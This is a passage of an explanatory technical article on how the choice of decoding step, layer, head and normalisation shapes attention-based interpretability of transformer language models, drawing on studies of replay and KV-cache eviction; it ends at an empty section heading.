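# How the choice of decoding step and layer affects attention-based interpretability of language models

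## What attention weights are and where in an answer they are read

Attention-based interpretability methods explain a language model's output by looking at the model's attention weights. A language model is a program that continues text. Most large ones are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. As a transformer processes each piece of text, it gives every earlier piece a number between 0 and 1, called an attention weight. A researcher who wants to know where an answer came from can shade each word of the prompt by its weight to see which words have the highest weights.

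The shading in an attention map depends on which weights were used to make it. A model computes new weights for every token of its answer in every layer, usually with dozens of sets per layer. Researchers select only some of these weights, combine them and report the result, so two studies of the same answer can use different weights.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The generation program picks one, appends it and runs the model again.

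Each token position in the model carries a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward network to the vector. At any point, the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, then converts the scores to probabilities. The vector at position i yields the prediction for position i + 1.

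An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. The original 2017 transformer had eight heads per layer. LLaMA 2-7B, which interpretability researchers often study, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

Each head uses learned matrices to turn a position's residual vector into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The names come from looking things up. In the account of *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, the query represents the information a position needs, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value holds the content itself. To process the token at position i, the head takes the dot product of that token's query q with the key k(j) of each visible token j, and divides by the square root of d, the length of the query vector:

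s(j) = q · k(j) / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(i))]

The exponentials make every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights sum to 1. The scores are divided by √d to help training. If the components of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so scores tend to be large when d is large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

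Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores doesn't change the weights, so a weight measures how well one token's key matched the query relative to the other keys. The full set of weights that one head in one layer assigns from one query position is called an attention row.

The sum in the denominator stops at position i because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. A token can therefore attend only to itself and the tokens before it. From here on, "earlier token" includes the current one.

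The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through an output matrix and writes it to the residual stream at position i. The weights therefore determine only where the head reads from. Other matrices, which Elhage and colleagues treat as a separable part of the computation, determine what it reads there and what it writes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output. A related oddity is the attention sink, a token, usually the first in the text, that receives large weights whatever its content.

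### Which query predicts which token

A language model generates text in two phases. During prefill it runs over the whole prompt in one parallel pass, and during decoding it takes in one new token per pass. *PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on sharing prefill among several models, gives equations for both phases, in which the prefill pass yields the first answer token, y1, and each later pass takes y(t−1) as input and yields y(t). The keys and values of earlier tokens stay in memory as the KV cache, so a decoding pass computes them only for the newest token, and each head compares that token's query with the keys in the cache.

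A decoding step here means one pass that produces one new token of the answer, so the pass over the prompt counts as step 1. For example, if the prompt is "The capital of France is", each word is one token, and the model answers "Paris" followed by a full stop, then step 1 produces "Paris" and step 2 produces the full stop.

| Step | Position of the query | Tokens in the row | Token predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
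| 1 | "is" (the prompt-end query) | 5 | "Paris" |
| 2 | "Paris" (the first decode query) | 6 | the full stop |
| 3 | the full stop | 7 | a marker that ends the answer |

With a prompt of n tokens, decoding step t uses the query at position n + t − 1 to predict the token at position n + t. The attention row for that query has n + t − 1 weights.

The query that produces a token is therefore at the preceding position. The weights used to predict "Paris" belong to the query at "is", and the weights at "Paris" are used to predict the full stop. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), which perturbs attention heads and measures the effects, takes its measurements at the final input position and explicitly states that the model predicts the first answer token from there. Other papers use more ambiguous wording. *LayerCake* (2025), a paper on making LLaMA's answers more factual,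 plots attention "from the first predicted answer token", which literally means the query at "Paris" but could also be read as the query that predicted "Paris". Papers also count steps differently. *Moment-KV* (2026), a method for compressing the cache, starts counting at the pass that processes the first generated token, which is step 2 in the table.

Prefill also computes a row of attention weights for every other prompt position, in every head. These rows affect the keys and values that later steps use. But the model's predictions at those positions are for prompt tokens that are already known, and studies of an answer usually exclude the rows.

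### From half a million rows to one score per token

The attention weight a(t, l, h, j) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to earlier token j at step t. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 rows of weights to predict each answer token, so a 500-token answer has 512,000 rows. If the prompt was 1,000 tokens long, those rows contain about 640 million weights. A study that uses only the last layer at the first prediction covers 32 rows, or one in 16,000.

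Standard software returns the lot on request. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the output as one element per generated token, each holding one element per layer, each of those an array over heads, query positions and attended tokens. A heat map of the prompt, though, has room for one number per token. Getting there means disposing of t, l and h, and every study does so by a series of choices:

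1. Which steps to read: the prompt-end query, some later query, or several queries pooled.
2. Which layers to include.
3. Which heads to include.
4. Which operation combines them, for instance a mean, a maximum or a product, and in what order.
5. How to normalise, which covers what to do with attention sinks, whether to rescale the rows afterwards, and whether to add or average the weights within a group of tokens.

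Two recent methods differ in the steps at which they read attention. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) reads the query at the last token of the answer, in the final layer, to find which parts of a model's written reasoning matter for judging whether its final answer is true. By the rule above, the model uses that query to predict whatever comes after the answer. *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (Upasani, Raju and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model's attention to decide which parts of a long prompt a bigger model needs. It pools attention over eight steps, because a single step's attention can favour certain positions regardless of their content.

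*LLMs Explain't* (2026), a critical study of such methods, describes averaging across heads, layers or both as the standard procedure. Upasani and colleagues instead take the maximum over all layers and heads, then average over steps. Suppose one of 1,024 heads gives token A a weight of 0.9 and the rest give it zero, while every head gives token B 0.05. Both methods summarize these weights correctly, but the maximum ranks A first (0.9 to 0.05) and the mean ranks B first (0.05 to roughly 0.0009). Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how information from input tokens reaches a later position.

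Some methods change the attention weights before combining them. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's loss would respond to a small change in that weight. It then takes absolute values, averages over heads and rescales each row back into a distribution. The result is a saliency score, which can rank tokens quite differently from the raw weights.

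Normalisation can change the result of a comparison between attention weights. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of how vision-language models refer to objects in unlikely scenes, averages over heads and then sets the first token's weight to zero, since that token often receives a disproportionate share. The remaining weights no longer sum to 1. If the first token held 0.6, rescaling the rest to sum to 1 would multiply each of them by 2.5, and the factor would be smaller in a row where the first token held less. Group size can also affect a comparison, because an attention share, the summed weight on a chosen group of tokens such as an instruction, tends to grow with the number of tokens in the group. Fang and colleagues sum the weights over each reasoning step, so longer steps tend to get larger shares, whereas *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* averages within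 steps.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025), which uses attention to detect hallucinations, combines three selections of attended tokens (the previous token, all past tokens, the input tokens) with three ways of combining heads, giving nine variants before any choice of layer. In a single head, a token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average weight on all past tokens is (1 − a)/n, where a is the current token's weight on itself and n is the number of past tokens. This average therefore depends only on the length of the text and how much the token attends to itself, not on how the remaining weight is distributed among past tokens.

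Fang and colleagues tested how the choice of answer token and layer affects results on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Their method learns from attention which reasoning steps to discard, then passes the rest to a detector of false answers, which they grade by AUROC (100 is perfect, 50 is chance). With a trained probe as the detector, reading attention at the first answer token gave 82.15 and at the last 86.44. With a detector based on how improbable the text looks to the model, the same change raised the score from 54.09 to 63.46. For a third detector, though, the middle token did slightly worse than the first. The choice of layer mattered about as much, with scores of roughly 83 for layers 0 to 7 and then an uneven rise to 86.44 at the final layer. These figures measure the attention scores only indirectly, through a filter that learned from them, and the smaller gaps may be noise,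 though the nine-point gap between tokens is less likely to be.

### Three claims that a score may have to support

Suppose researchers have chosen how to read the attention weights, and the word "France" gets a score of 0.3. They might use that score to support a claim about where the model attended, which tokens influenced the output, or why the model behaves as it does. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

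A description of where the model attended can be read directly from the weights, as long as it specifies the steps, layers and heads. "The model attended to France" is incomplete without them, because some heads at some steps will have done so and others will not. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) class this kind of description as a factual explanation, and contrast it with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have happened if some part had been missing.

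Influence is a counterfactual measure of how much the output changes when someone removes or alters a token, or access to it. Ferrando and colleagues give the simplest version, which doesn't use attention weights. The method is to delete the token, run the model again and subtract the new probability of the output from the old one. If deleting "France" cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.1, the influence of "France" is 0.8.

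Inferring influence from attention weights requires extra assumptions, and *LLMs Explain't* states two. The first is that the vector at each position still represents its original token deep in the network. The second is that attention traces the flow of meaningful content. The first assumption seems doubtful because heads in lower layers have already added information from other positions to the residual stream. For example, a head in layer 20 that attends heavily to "is" may be collecting information that an earlier head brought there from "France". Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights track influence well enough in practice to count as explanations.

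The word "influence" is confusing because papers use it for different measurements. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* uses it for gradient-weighted attention, although calculating this measure involves removing nothing from the model. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* uses it for how much a later site inside the model responds per unit of perturbation at an earlier one. That paper uses "importance" for how much of its lead the correct answer loses when an average replaces a component's activity.

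The most ambitious claims are about why a model behaves as it does, because they must identify a mechanism that also holds on new inputs. Kadem and Zheng warn that an explanation can be plausible (it fits human intuition) without being faithful (it correctly predicts what interventions will do). For example, a highlighted "France" in an attention map looks like a reason for the model's answer, but that explanation may not be faithful.

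In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) propose that a model writing code for a list of subtasks frequently re-reads the task description, compares it with the code written so far and continues with what is missing, rather than carrying its current goal forward from token to token. They base this claim about attention during generation on an intervention rather than on heat maps. They first located 122 heads, in layers 28 to 55 of a 64-layer model, whose outputs encode the upcoming subtask. Then they changed what these heads read from the task description while the model was partway through a subtask, and the model switched to implementing a different subtask.

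In further tests, they blocked about 93% of the heads above layer 19 from reading the relevant text, leaving only the 122 with access, and the model could still mostly do the next subtask. It could also mostly do the subtask in the reverse test, where they restricted the 122 heads to the first token. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250 heads from reading the text. The 122 heads are therefore enough for the subtask, but other heads can evidently do the same work, which no attention row from an undisturbed run would have revealed.

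## Why attention changes from one generated token to the next

While a model generates an answer, the prompt's keys stay the same, but at every step each head computes a new query and attends over one more token. The new query can change which prompt tokens rank highest. The additional token lowers the weights of all prompt tokens by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking.

### Fixed keys and changing queries

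Because of the causal mask, the residual vector at the third prompt token depends only on the first three tokens in every layer, so later tokens can't change it. The token's key and value are computed from that vector, so they don't change either, and Hugging Face's software can cache them. The model uses each query for only one step. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that computing later tokens requires earlier keys and values but never earlier queries, so the cache usually omits queries.

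Write s(t, i) for the score that a head gives to token i at step t, and Z(t) for the softmax denominator, which covers prompt and generated tokens alike. The weight a(t, i) is exp(s(t, i)) / Z(t), so dividing the weight of prompt token i by the weight of prompt token j cancels Z(t):

a(t, i) / a(t, j) = exp(s(t, i) − s(t, j)) = exp(q(t) · [k(i) − k(j)] / √d)

The difference k(i) − k(j) is constant for a given prompt, so only q(t) can change the ratio of the two weights. Generated tokens appear in Z(t), but there they scale both weights by the same factor, so they can change the ratio only by changing the query. In the first layer, only the current token can do this, because the query is computed from its embedding alone. If the model writes "the" twice, a first-layer head has the same query both times, apart from position. In deeper layers the two queries can differ, because earlier layers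 have added information from the surrounding text.

In a small example, vectors have length 4, so √d = 2, and two prompt tokens have keys k(A) = (2, 0, 0, 0) and k(B) = (0, 2, 0, 0). The query at the end of the prompt is (3, 1, 2, 0), so A scores 3 and B scores 1. The model then generates a token with key (0, 0, 4, 0) and query (1, 2, 0, 0). The middle row of the table shows a hypothetical case that keeps the old query and adds only the new token.

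| Query | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on generated token | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-end query | 0.881 | 0.119 | none yet | 7.4 |
| Old query, longer row | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 7.4 |
| First decode query | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.37 |

In the middle row, the generated token receives 70% of the weight, but A still has 7.4 times as much as B. With the new query, B has 2.7 times as much as A. A heat map would therefore show A as the important token at step 1 and B at step 2.

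Position can also change the ratio. Many models, including the Qwen and Pythia families, use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of components in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects a score only through the distance between query and key, as Xiang (2026) notes in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. The rotated key in the cache stays fixed, and the ratio formula still holds if q and k stand for the rotated vectors. But the query rotates further with each new token, so the ratio can change even if the query is the same before rotation.

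Suppose a head had only one such pair, rotating by 0.1 radians per token, and gave each token a score of 2 cos(0.1 × distance). If token A is 10 tokens back and token B is 30 tokens back, A gets 21 times the weight of B. Twenty tokens later, the distances are 30 and 50, and B gets 13 times the weight of A. Real heads add up many pairs that rotate at different speeds, so distance alone probably rarely causes such a complete reversal.

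The ratio formula applies within one head but not to an average over heads, because each head has its own Z(t). Suppose one head gives A and B weights of 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.7. A then has the higher average, 0.5 to B's 0.4. If generated text reduces the first head's prompt weights to a quarter of their previous values but doesn't change the second head's, B has the higher average, about 0.36 to A's 0.2, even though the ratio of A to B within each head is the same as before.

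### Dilution

The simplest case of dilution is a head that spreads its attention evenly. With n prompt tokens and m generated tokens in the row, every token gets 1/(n + m), and the prompt's attention share is

n / (n + m)

If a head attends equally to every token, a 200-token prompt receives 80% of its attention after 50 generated tokens (200/250) and 20% after 800 (200/1,000). Each prompt token's weight drops from 0.4% to 0.1%, but the prompt tokens' weights remain equal to one another.

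Few trained heads are this even. To cover the rest, let r be the average weight of a generated token divided by the average weight of a prompt token in the same row. The share is then

n / (n + r·m)

With r = 4, the same prompt receives 50% of the attention after 50 generated tokens and about 6% after 800. Growth in m dilutes the prompt's share, whereas a rise in r means that the head has shifted towards generated text. r can be calculated from the attention row.

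If the query stays the same, each new token lowers every existing attention weight because it adds a positive term to the softmax denominator. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) cites a proof of this. In practice the query changes, so a prompt token can gain weight as the row grows, as B did in the table.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general bound. If the highest and lowest scores in a row of N tokens differ by δ, every weight lies between

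e^(−δ) / N and e^δ / N

The upper limit follows because the numerator is at most the exponential of the highest score, while each of the N terms in the denominator is at least the exponential of the lowest. Summing over the prompt, as Xiang does for any group of tokens, shows that the prompt's share of attention is at most n·e^δ / (n + m). If δ stays below a fixed bound as the text grows, this share must eventually fall towards zero. Veličković and colleagues show that δ always has such a bound in a transformer with a finite vocabulary.

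This can take a very large number of tokens, though. When they ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Gemma 2B, δ averaged 5.7 across heads, and e^5.7 is about 300. For a 200-token prompt, the upper bound would therefore drop below 100% only after some 60,000 tokens. Xiang measured median spreads of 17 to 18 in the early layers of a trained Pythia-160m. At those spreads, the drop would take several billion tokens, so Xiang calls the bound uninformative for trained networks at the lengths tested.

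Larger gaps between attention scores can also offset dilution. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a head keeps half its attention on one of N tokens only if that token's score exceeds the others by about ln N. This gap is 5.5 for 250 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000, so a query that widens it by 1.4 offsets a fourfold increase in length. The prompt's share of attention will therefore probably fall over an answer of ordinary length, but this is not inevitable.

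The formulas above assume ordinary softmax, but some researchers have tried replacing it to prevent dilution. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes a softmax that adjusts to the size of the context, so that the largest weight can stay close to 1. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* studies α-entmax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero, so adding irrelevant tokens doesn't necessarily lower the other weights.

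Attention in trained models can deviate from n / (n + m). Xiang measured the attention that the first block of Qwen2.5-0.5B gave to a prompt over the next 2,048 tokens of text. On average it fell in inverse proportion to distance, as dilution predicts, but it varied by about 30% above and below that trend. Dilution alone would roughly halve the prompt's share each time the distance doubled, but the share fell by only a quarter over one doubling and by about 60% over another. Xiang attributes these swings to position and suspects the rotary encoding, but hasn't linked them to its frequencies. In the second block, the share fell slightly more slowly than dilution predicts. These results cover two blocks of one small model, so they don't establish how deeper layers behave.

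### What renormalising removes

Researchers who care only about the ranking of prompt tokens can divide each prompt token's weight by the prompt's total share. Z(t) cancels again, and the result is a softmax over the prompt alone:

exp(s(t, i)) / [exp(s(t, 1)) + … + exp(s(t, n))]

Renormalising attention over the prompt tokens removes dilution, because the number of generated tokens no longer affects the result. It also removes r, the ratio of the average weight on a generated token to the average weight on a prompt token. Suppose a head spreads its prompt attention evenly over 200 tokens and the prompt's share is 20%. There could be 800 generated tokens with r = 1, or 50 with r = 16. The renormalised row is 0.5% per prompt token in both cases, even though the second involves a real shift towards the model's own text. Reporting the prompt's share and the numbers of prompt and generated tokens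 alongside the renormalised row distinguishes the two cases.

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. For the query that produced the answer, the researchers selected heads that respond to the letters and normalised their attention over the original letters. The attention curves had much the same shape with and without reasoning, with most of the weight on the first and last letters.

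In the few trials for which Xue and colleagues also plotted absolute shares, the final query gave part of its attention to the counts and conclusions that the model had just written. The normalised curves exclude those tokens by construction, and taken alone they would suggest that reasoning changed little about what the final query attends to. The team chose these trials as illustrations, although most of the others they inspected looked similar.

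### Recovering every step by replay

A researcher can recover the attention rows without saving them during generation by appending the finished answer to the prompt and running the whole text through the model in one causal pass. At position n + t − 1, the mask exposes exactly the tokens that the model had at step t, so the pass produces the same query, keys and attention row, up to numerical error.

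Reading attention only from the query at the end of the prompt can make sense, for instance when the answer is a single token or when a method has to decide which parts of the prompt to keep before any answer exists. But researchers studying a finished 500-token answer can get the attention from all 500 steps with roughly the compute of one more prefill.

Replay also lets users obtain attention weights for text generated with fast attention code, which doesn't usually return them. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention builds the full attention matrix in memory, whereas optimised versions such as FlashAttention work through it in small blocks. According to the documentation of EasyDeL, another software library, FlashAttention typically doesn't compute or return the weights. In Hugging Face's library, users can switch implementations without reloading the model,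 so they can generate with the fast code and replay with the basic version, known as "eager".

Memory then becomes the main constraint. If the software returns full square matrices, a model with 1,024 heads produces 2.3 billion attention weights for a 1,500-token text, which take up 4.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A 10,000-token text would need about 205 gigabytes. Processing one layer at a time and keeping only the required rows or sums avoids most of this. Another option is to save the residual vectors during generation and compute the attention weights from them later. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) rebuilt keys and values bit for bit from these vectors in every full-attention model it tested, and a head's queries come from the same vectors.

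### How exact a replay is

A replay must use the original token IDs because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that retokenising decoded text can change the sequence. If the model generated a word as two tokens and the tokeniser encodes it as one, every later attention row is off by one position.

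Each query in the replay must also have access to the same tokens as during generation. Hugging Face's guide to caches describes sliding-window layers, which drop the oldest tokens as new ones arrive. This rule is part of the model, so a replay with the correct mask reproduces it. But some serving systems save memory by evicting tokens that seem unimportant. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) tests such methods with up to 90% of the cache removed. An ordinary replay restores the evicted tokens and gives them attention weights that the model never computed during generation.

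Even with identical tokens, the computed values differ slightly because computers round after each addition. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and that order varies with the software and the batch size. Reinforcement learning provides a good measure of this error because, on a large scale, one program generates answers and a second recomputes each token's probability with the same weights. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared two such programs on answers to 2,048 maths problems. For Qwen3-8B, the KL divergence between their probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.00064.

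The divergence was more than twice as high, at 0.0015, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models send each token through a few of their many feed-forward networks, called experts. When two experts have nearly equal routing scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses. In the replay, about 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Recording the original decisions and reusing them cut the divergence to 0.00075.

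A low average can hide a few large errors. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examined one sentence generated by Qwen3-8B and found close agreement at most positions, but at one position the second program ranked a different token first. In training runs with a smaller model, the largest gaps in log-probability were close to 1, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The paper's generation engine removes the gap by sharing the second program's model code and fixing the order of additions.

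*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares generation with and without a KV cache on the same hardware. About 1% of tokens changed at 16-bit precision and none at 32-bit. The paper also reports a mean KL divergence above 10 in its main experiment, compared with 0.11 in the precision test. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the larger figure, so the 32-bit result is more useful for anyone planning a replay.

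These figures all describe output probabilities, and errors in attention weights may be larger or smaller. But if the generation software logged each token's probability, a researcher can easily compare those probabilities with the replay's and distrust the attention rows wherever the two disagree.

### Sampled answers and text from elsewhere

Most systems draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, but *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that answers can still differ between two 16-bit number formats. To study a particular answer, researchers therefore have to replay its saved tokens rather than generate it again.

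Every sampled answer to a prompt has the same attention rows at step 1, up to rounding, because the model computes them from the prompt alone, before the first random draw. If the model answers "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, attention at that step can't explain the difference. The rows can diverge only from step 2, when the queries come from sampled tokens that may differ between runs. A claim about how a model attends while answering a prompt therefore needs several sampled answers, each replayed separately.

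Replay works equally well on text that the model didn't write, such as a human answer, an edited one or the output of another model. Xiang put the same human-written passages after different prompts, so that any difference in the model's internal state had to come from the prompt. But the attention rows for such text show how the model processes it, not how it was produced. If a person writes "Lyon" after "The capital of France is", the row at "is" is still the one from which the model would predict "Paris", so a heat map of that row doesn't explain "Lyon". The next query comes from a token that the model would almost never have produced, and the rows from there on may differ from those in its own answers. In a preliminary test by Xiang, the prompt's effect faded at about the same rate in human-written and model-written text, but individual attention rows may still differ.

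## How closely attention at the first prediction matches the rest of the answer

Researchers who read attention only at the prompt-end query use one row of attention weights per head to represent the whole answer. The more later queries attend to other parts of the prompt, the more this misses. Engineers who shrink the KV cache have measured this difference directly, because their methods fail if the answer needs prompt tokens to which the prompt-end queries gave little weight.

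### The guess behind cache compression

The KV cache grows with every token. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (Galim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at over 16 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. Eviction methods save memory by deleting the keys and values of prompt tokens that seem unimportant, often all at once right after prefill. Deleted tokens can't be recovered, so these methods must predict which prompt tokens the answer's queries will attend to before the model generates the answer.

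Galim and colleagues define the importance of a prompt token as its average attention weight over all the output's queries. Once the answer is finished, anyone with the full cache can compute this average and compare it with the earlier guess. A researcher who explains an answer with a heat map from the query at the end of the prompt is also guessing that this query's attention matches the average, and can check by replaying the answer through the model.

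Early eviction methods assumed that important tokens stay important. In *Scissorhands*, Liu, Liao and colleagues (2023) called this the persistence of importance and tested it on OPT, an older family of language models. They counted a token as pivotal if a query gave it more than 1/t of its attention, roughly the share it would get if attention were spread evenly over t tokens. They collected all the pivotal tokens from the first half of a text. Of the first-half tokens that were pivotal for queries in the second half, over 95% were already in this collection in most layers, though the share dipped in the later layers.

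But the collection pools every row in half a text, so the ratio can be high even when individual rows differ. Suppose each query attends to 10 tokens picked at random from the same 200. After 100 queries, the collection contains over 99% of the 200, so the persistence ratio is over 99% too. Any two queries, though, share only half a token on average. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to keep a token that some query has attended to, but weak evidence that one row resembles another. The method in *H2O* (2023) pools attention in a similar way. It ranks tokens by the attention they have accumulated so far and evicts at most one per step.

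### SnapKV's case for stability

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, tested whether attention at the end of the prompt predicts which prompt tokens the answer will use. They used conversations from UltraChat, a collection of 1.4 million multi-turn dialogues, that had prompts of over 3,000 tokens and responses of over 512. They divided the end of each prompt into 20 windows of 128 tokens, averaged the attention weights within each window, and compared the tokens with high averages to those that received high attention during generation. The tokens selected using the last window were very similar to those that received high attention during generation.

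A second test divided the response into four windows of 128 tokens and compared each with the last window of the prompt. The paper describes the overlap as high in all four and plots it layer by layer, but gives no number in the text.

When Li and colleagues asked Mistral-7B different questions about the same document, the tokens selected as important overlapped less. So the stability they found holds within one answer, and doesn't mean that the same passages matter for every question. The prompt's last window predicted the response about equally well whether the question came before or after the document.

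Their eviction method adds up the attention from the last few prompt queries, separately for each head, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens along with their neighbours. Keeping the neighbours matters because, without them, a model might retrieve the country code of a phone number and make up the rest. The words with the most attention on a heat map can likewise be only part of what the model uses.

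### The jump at the first generated token

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeferKV*, compared single queries instead of windows. They ran Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on four tasks: summarising government reports (GovReport), news articles (MultiNews) and meetings (QMSum), and completing code (RepoBench-P). Using 30 examples for each pair of model and task, they generated 360 answers with the full cache.

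For each answer, Wang and colleagues tested the last 32 prompt queries and the first eight decode queries. The reference was the attention averaged over the decode queries from the ninth to the end of the answer, so it included none of the tested queries. They count decode queries from the first generated token, so their ninth decode query belongs to step 10 if the pass over the prompt is step 1.

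All the comparisons cover the prompt minus its last 32 tokens, and the researchers rescaled every row to sum to 1 over the remaining tokens. The study therefore measures only how attention moves within the prompt, not dilution or a shift towards the model's own text.

The first of their two measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares distributions p and o by way of their average, m = (p + o)/2:

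JSD(p, o) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(o ‖ m)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Wang and colleagues report 1 − JSD as a similarity. Their other measure, top-512 recall, is the fraction of the reference's 512 highest-weighted tokens that are also in the query's top 512. They computed both measures for each head separately, then averaged over heads, layers and answers.

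| Move | Gain in similarity | Gain in recall | Extra matches out of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-end query to first decode query | 0.056 | 0.052 | about 27 |
| One decode query to the next (average) | 0.009 | 0.007 | about 4 |

The jump at the boundary is six to seven times the average later gain. Some gain would come from distance alone, since later queries are closer to the text that the reference covers, and agreement also tended to rise towards the end of the prompt. But every move shortens the distance by one token, so distance can't explain why the gain at the boundary is so much larger. A more likely reason is that the query now comes from a token of the answer. The seven later moves together add about 0.06 in similarity and 0.05 in recall, roughly as much as the jump at the boundary.

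How much a gain of 0.05 means depends on whether the starting level is 0.3 or 0.9. Wang and colleagues show the absolute levels only as plotted curves, and call the prompt queries' agreement with the reference "moderate". Attention at the end of the prompt therefore identifies only some of what the answer attends to.

The missing part can determine whether the model answers correctly. Wang and colleagues built DeferKV, an eviction method that waits for the first decode query and combines it with the last 31 prompt queries. They compared it with SnapKV on RULER, a benchmark that includes finding facts hidden in long texts. In one test with a single hidden fact, an 8,000-token text and 1,024 tokens kept per layer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 12% with SnapKV and 99.6% with DeferKV. In a harder test that surrounds the fact with similar distractors, it scored 7.8% with SnapKV and 5.6% with DeferKV, compared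 with 98.8% with the full cache. Even the first decode query apparently failed to pick out the right tokens in the harder test.

### Queries from a wrong answer

A year earlier, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lookahead Q-Cache*, had found a similar jump with a different design. They slid a window of eight queries from the prompt into the response on GovReport and selected 1,024 prompt tokens at each position. They measured each window's recall, the fraction of the tokens selected using all the response's queries that the window also selected. Recall was higher for windows near the end of the prompt than for earlier ones, and it rose suddenly once one or two generated tokens entered the window. Unlike in DeferKV, the queries in a response window also help select the tokens it is compared against. This probably inflates recall only slightly, since eight queries are under 3% of a 300-token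 summary.

A system that has to evict tokens before the answer exists can't use the real response queries, so the researchers used queries from a short draft instead. The model first writes a few tokens with a heavily reduced cache, which often gives a poor answer. The system saves the draft's queries, called pseudo-queries, and uses them to choose which tokens to keep from the original cache. Recall was lower than with real response queries, but the same jump appeared. On LongBench, a benchmark of long-document tasks, the method beat existing ones by 1 to 4 points. The draft's length mattered more than its quality.

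In one case that the researchers examined closely, the draft and the correct answer differed in meaning, but their queries lay close together in a two-dimensional projection and apart from the prompt's. Galim and colleagues offer a partial explanation. For a single attention head, they prove that if each of the draft's input vectors is within ε of the true one, and the prompt's vectors have bounded length, the error in the importance scores is at most

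ε · ‖W(q) W(k)ᵀ‖

where W(q) and W(k) are the head's query and key matrices. A draft can contain the wrong facts and still select nearly the right tokens, as long as its vectors stay close to those of the real answer.

This is a problem for explaining errors with heat maps. If a model attends to much the same prompt tokens for a wrong answer as for the right one, those tokens don't explain why the answers differ. The difference might still come from how the model divides its attention weight among the tokens, which a selection of 1,024 tokens doesn't record.

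Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, tested how much results depend on which continuation supplies the queries. With a budget of 128 tokens, Mistral-7B scored 35.87 on LongBench with prompt queries only, 39.81 with one sampled continuation and 40.28 with several. One continuation therefore gave about 89% of the gain from using several, which suggests that different samples mostly depend on the same prompt tokens. Adding continuations changed only about 20% of the tokens kept in the cache, but these were evidently important.

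### Why high overlap and a clear jump are compatible

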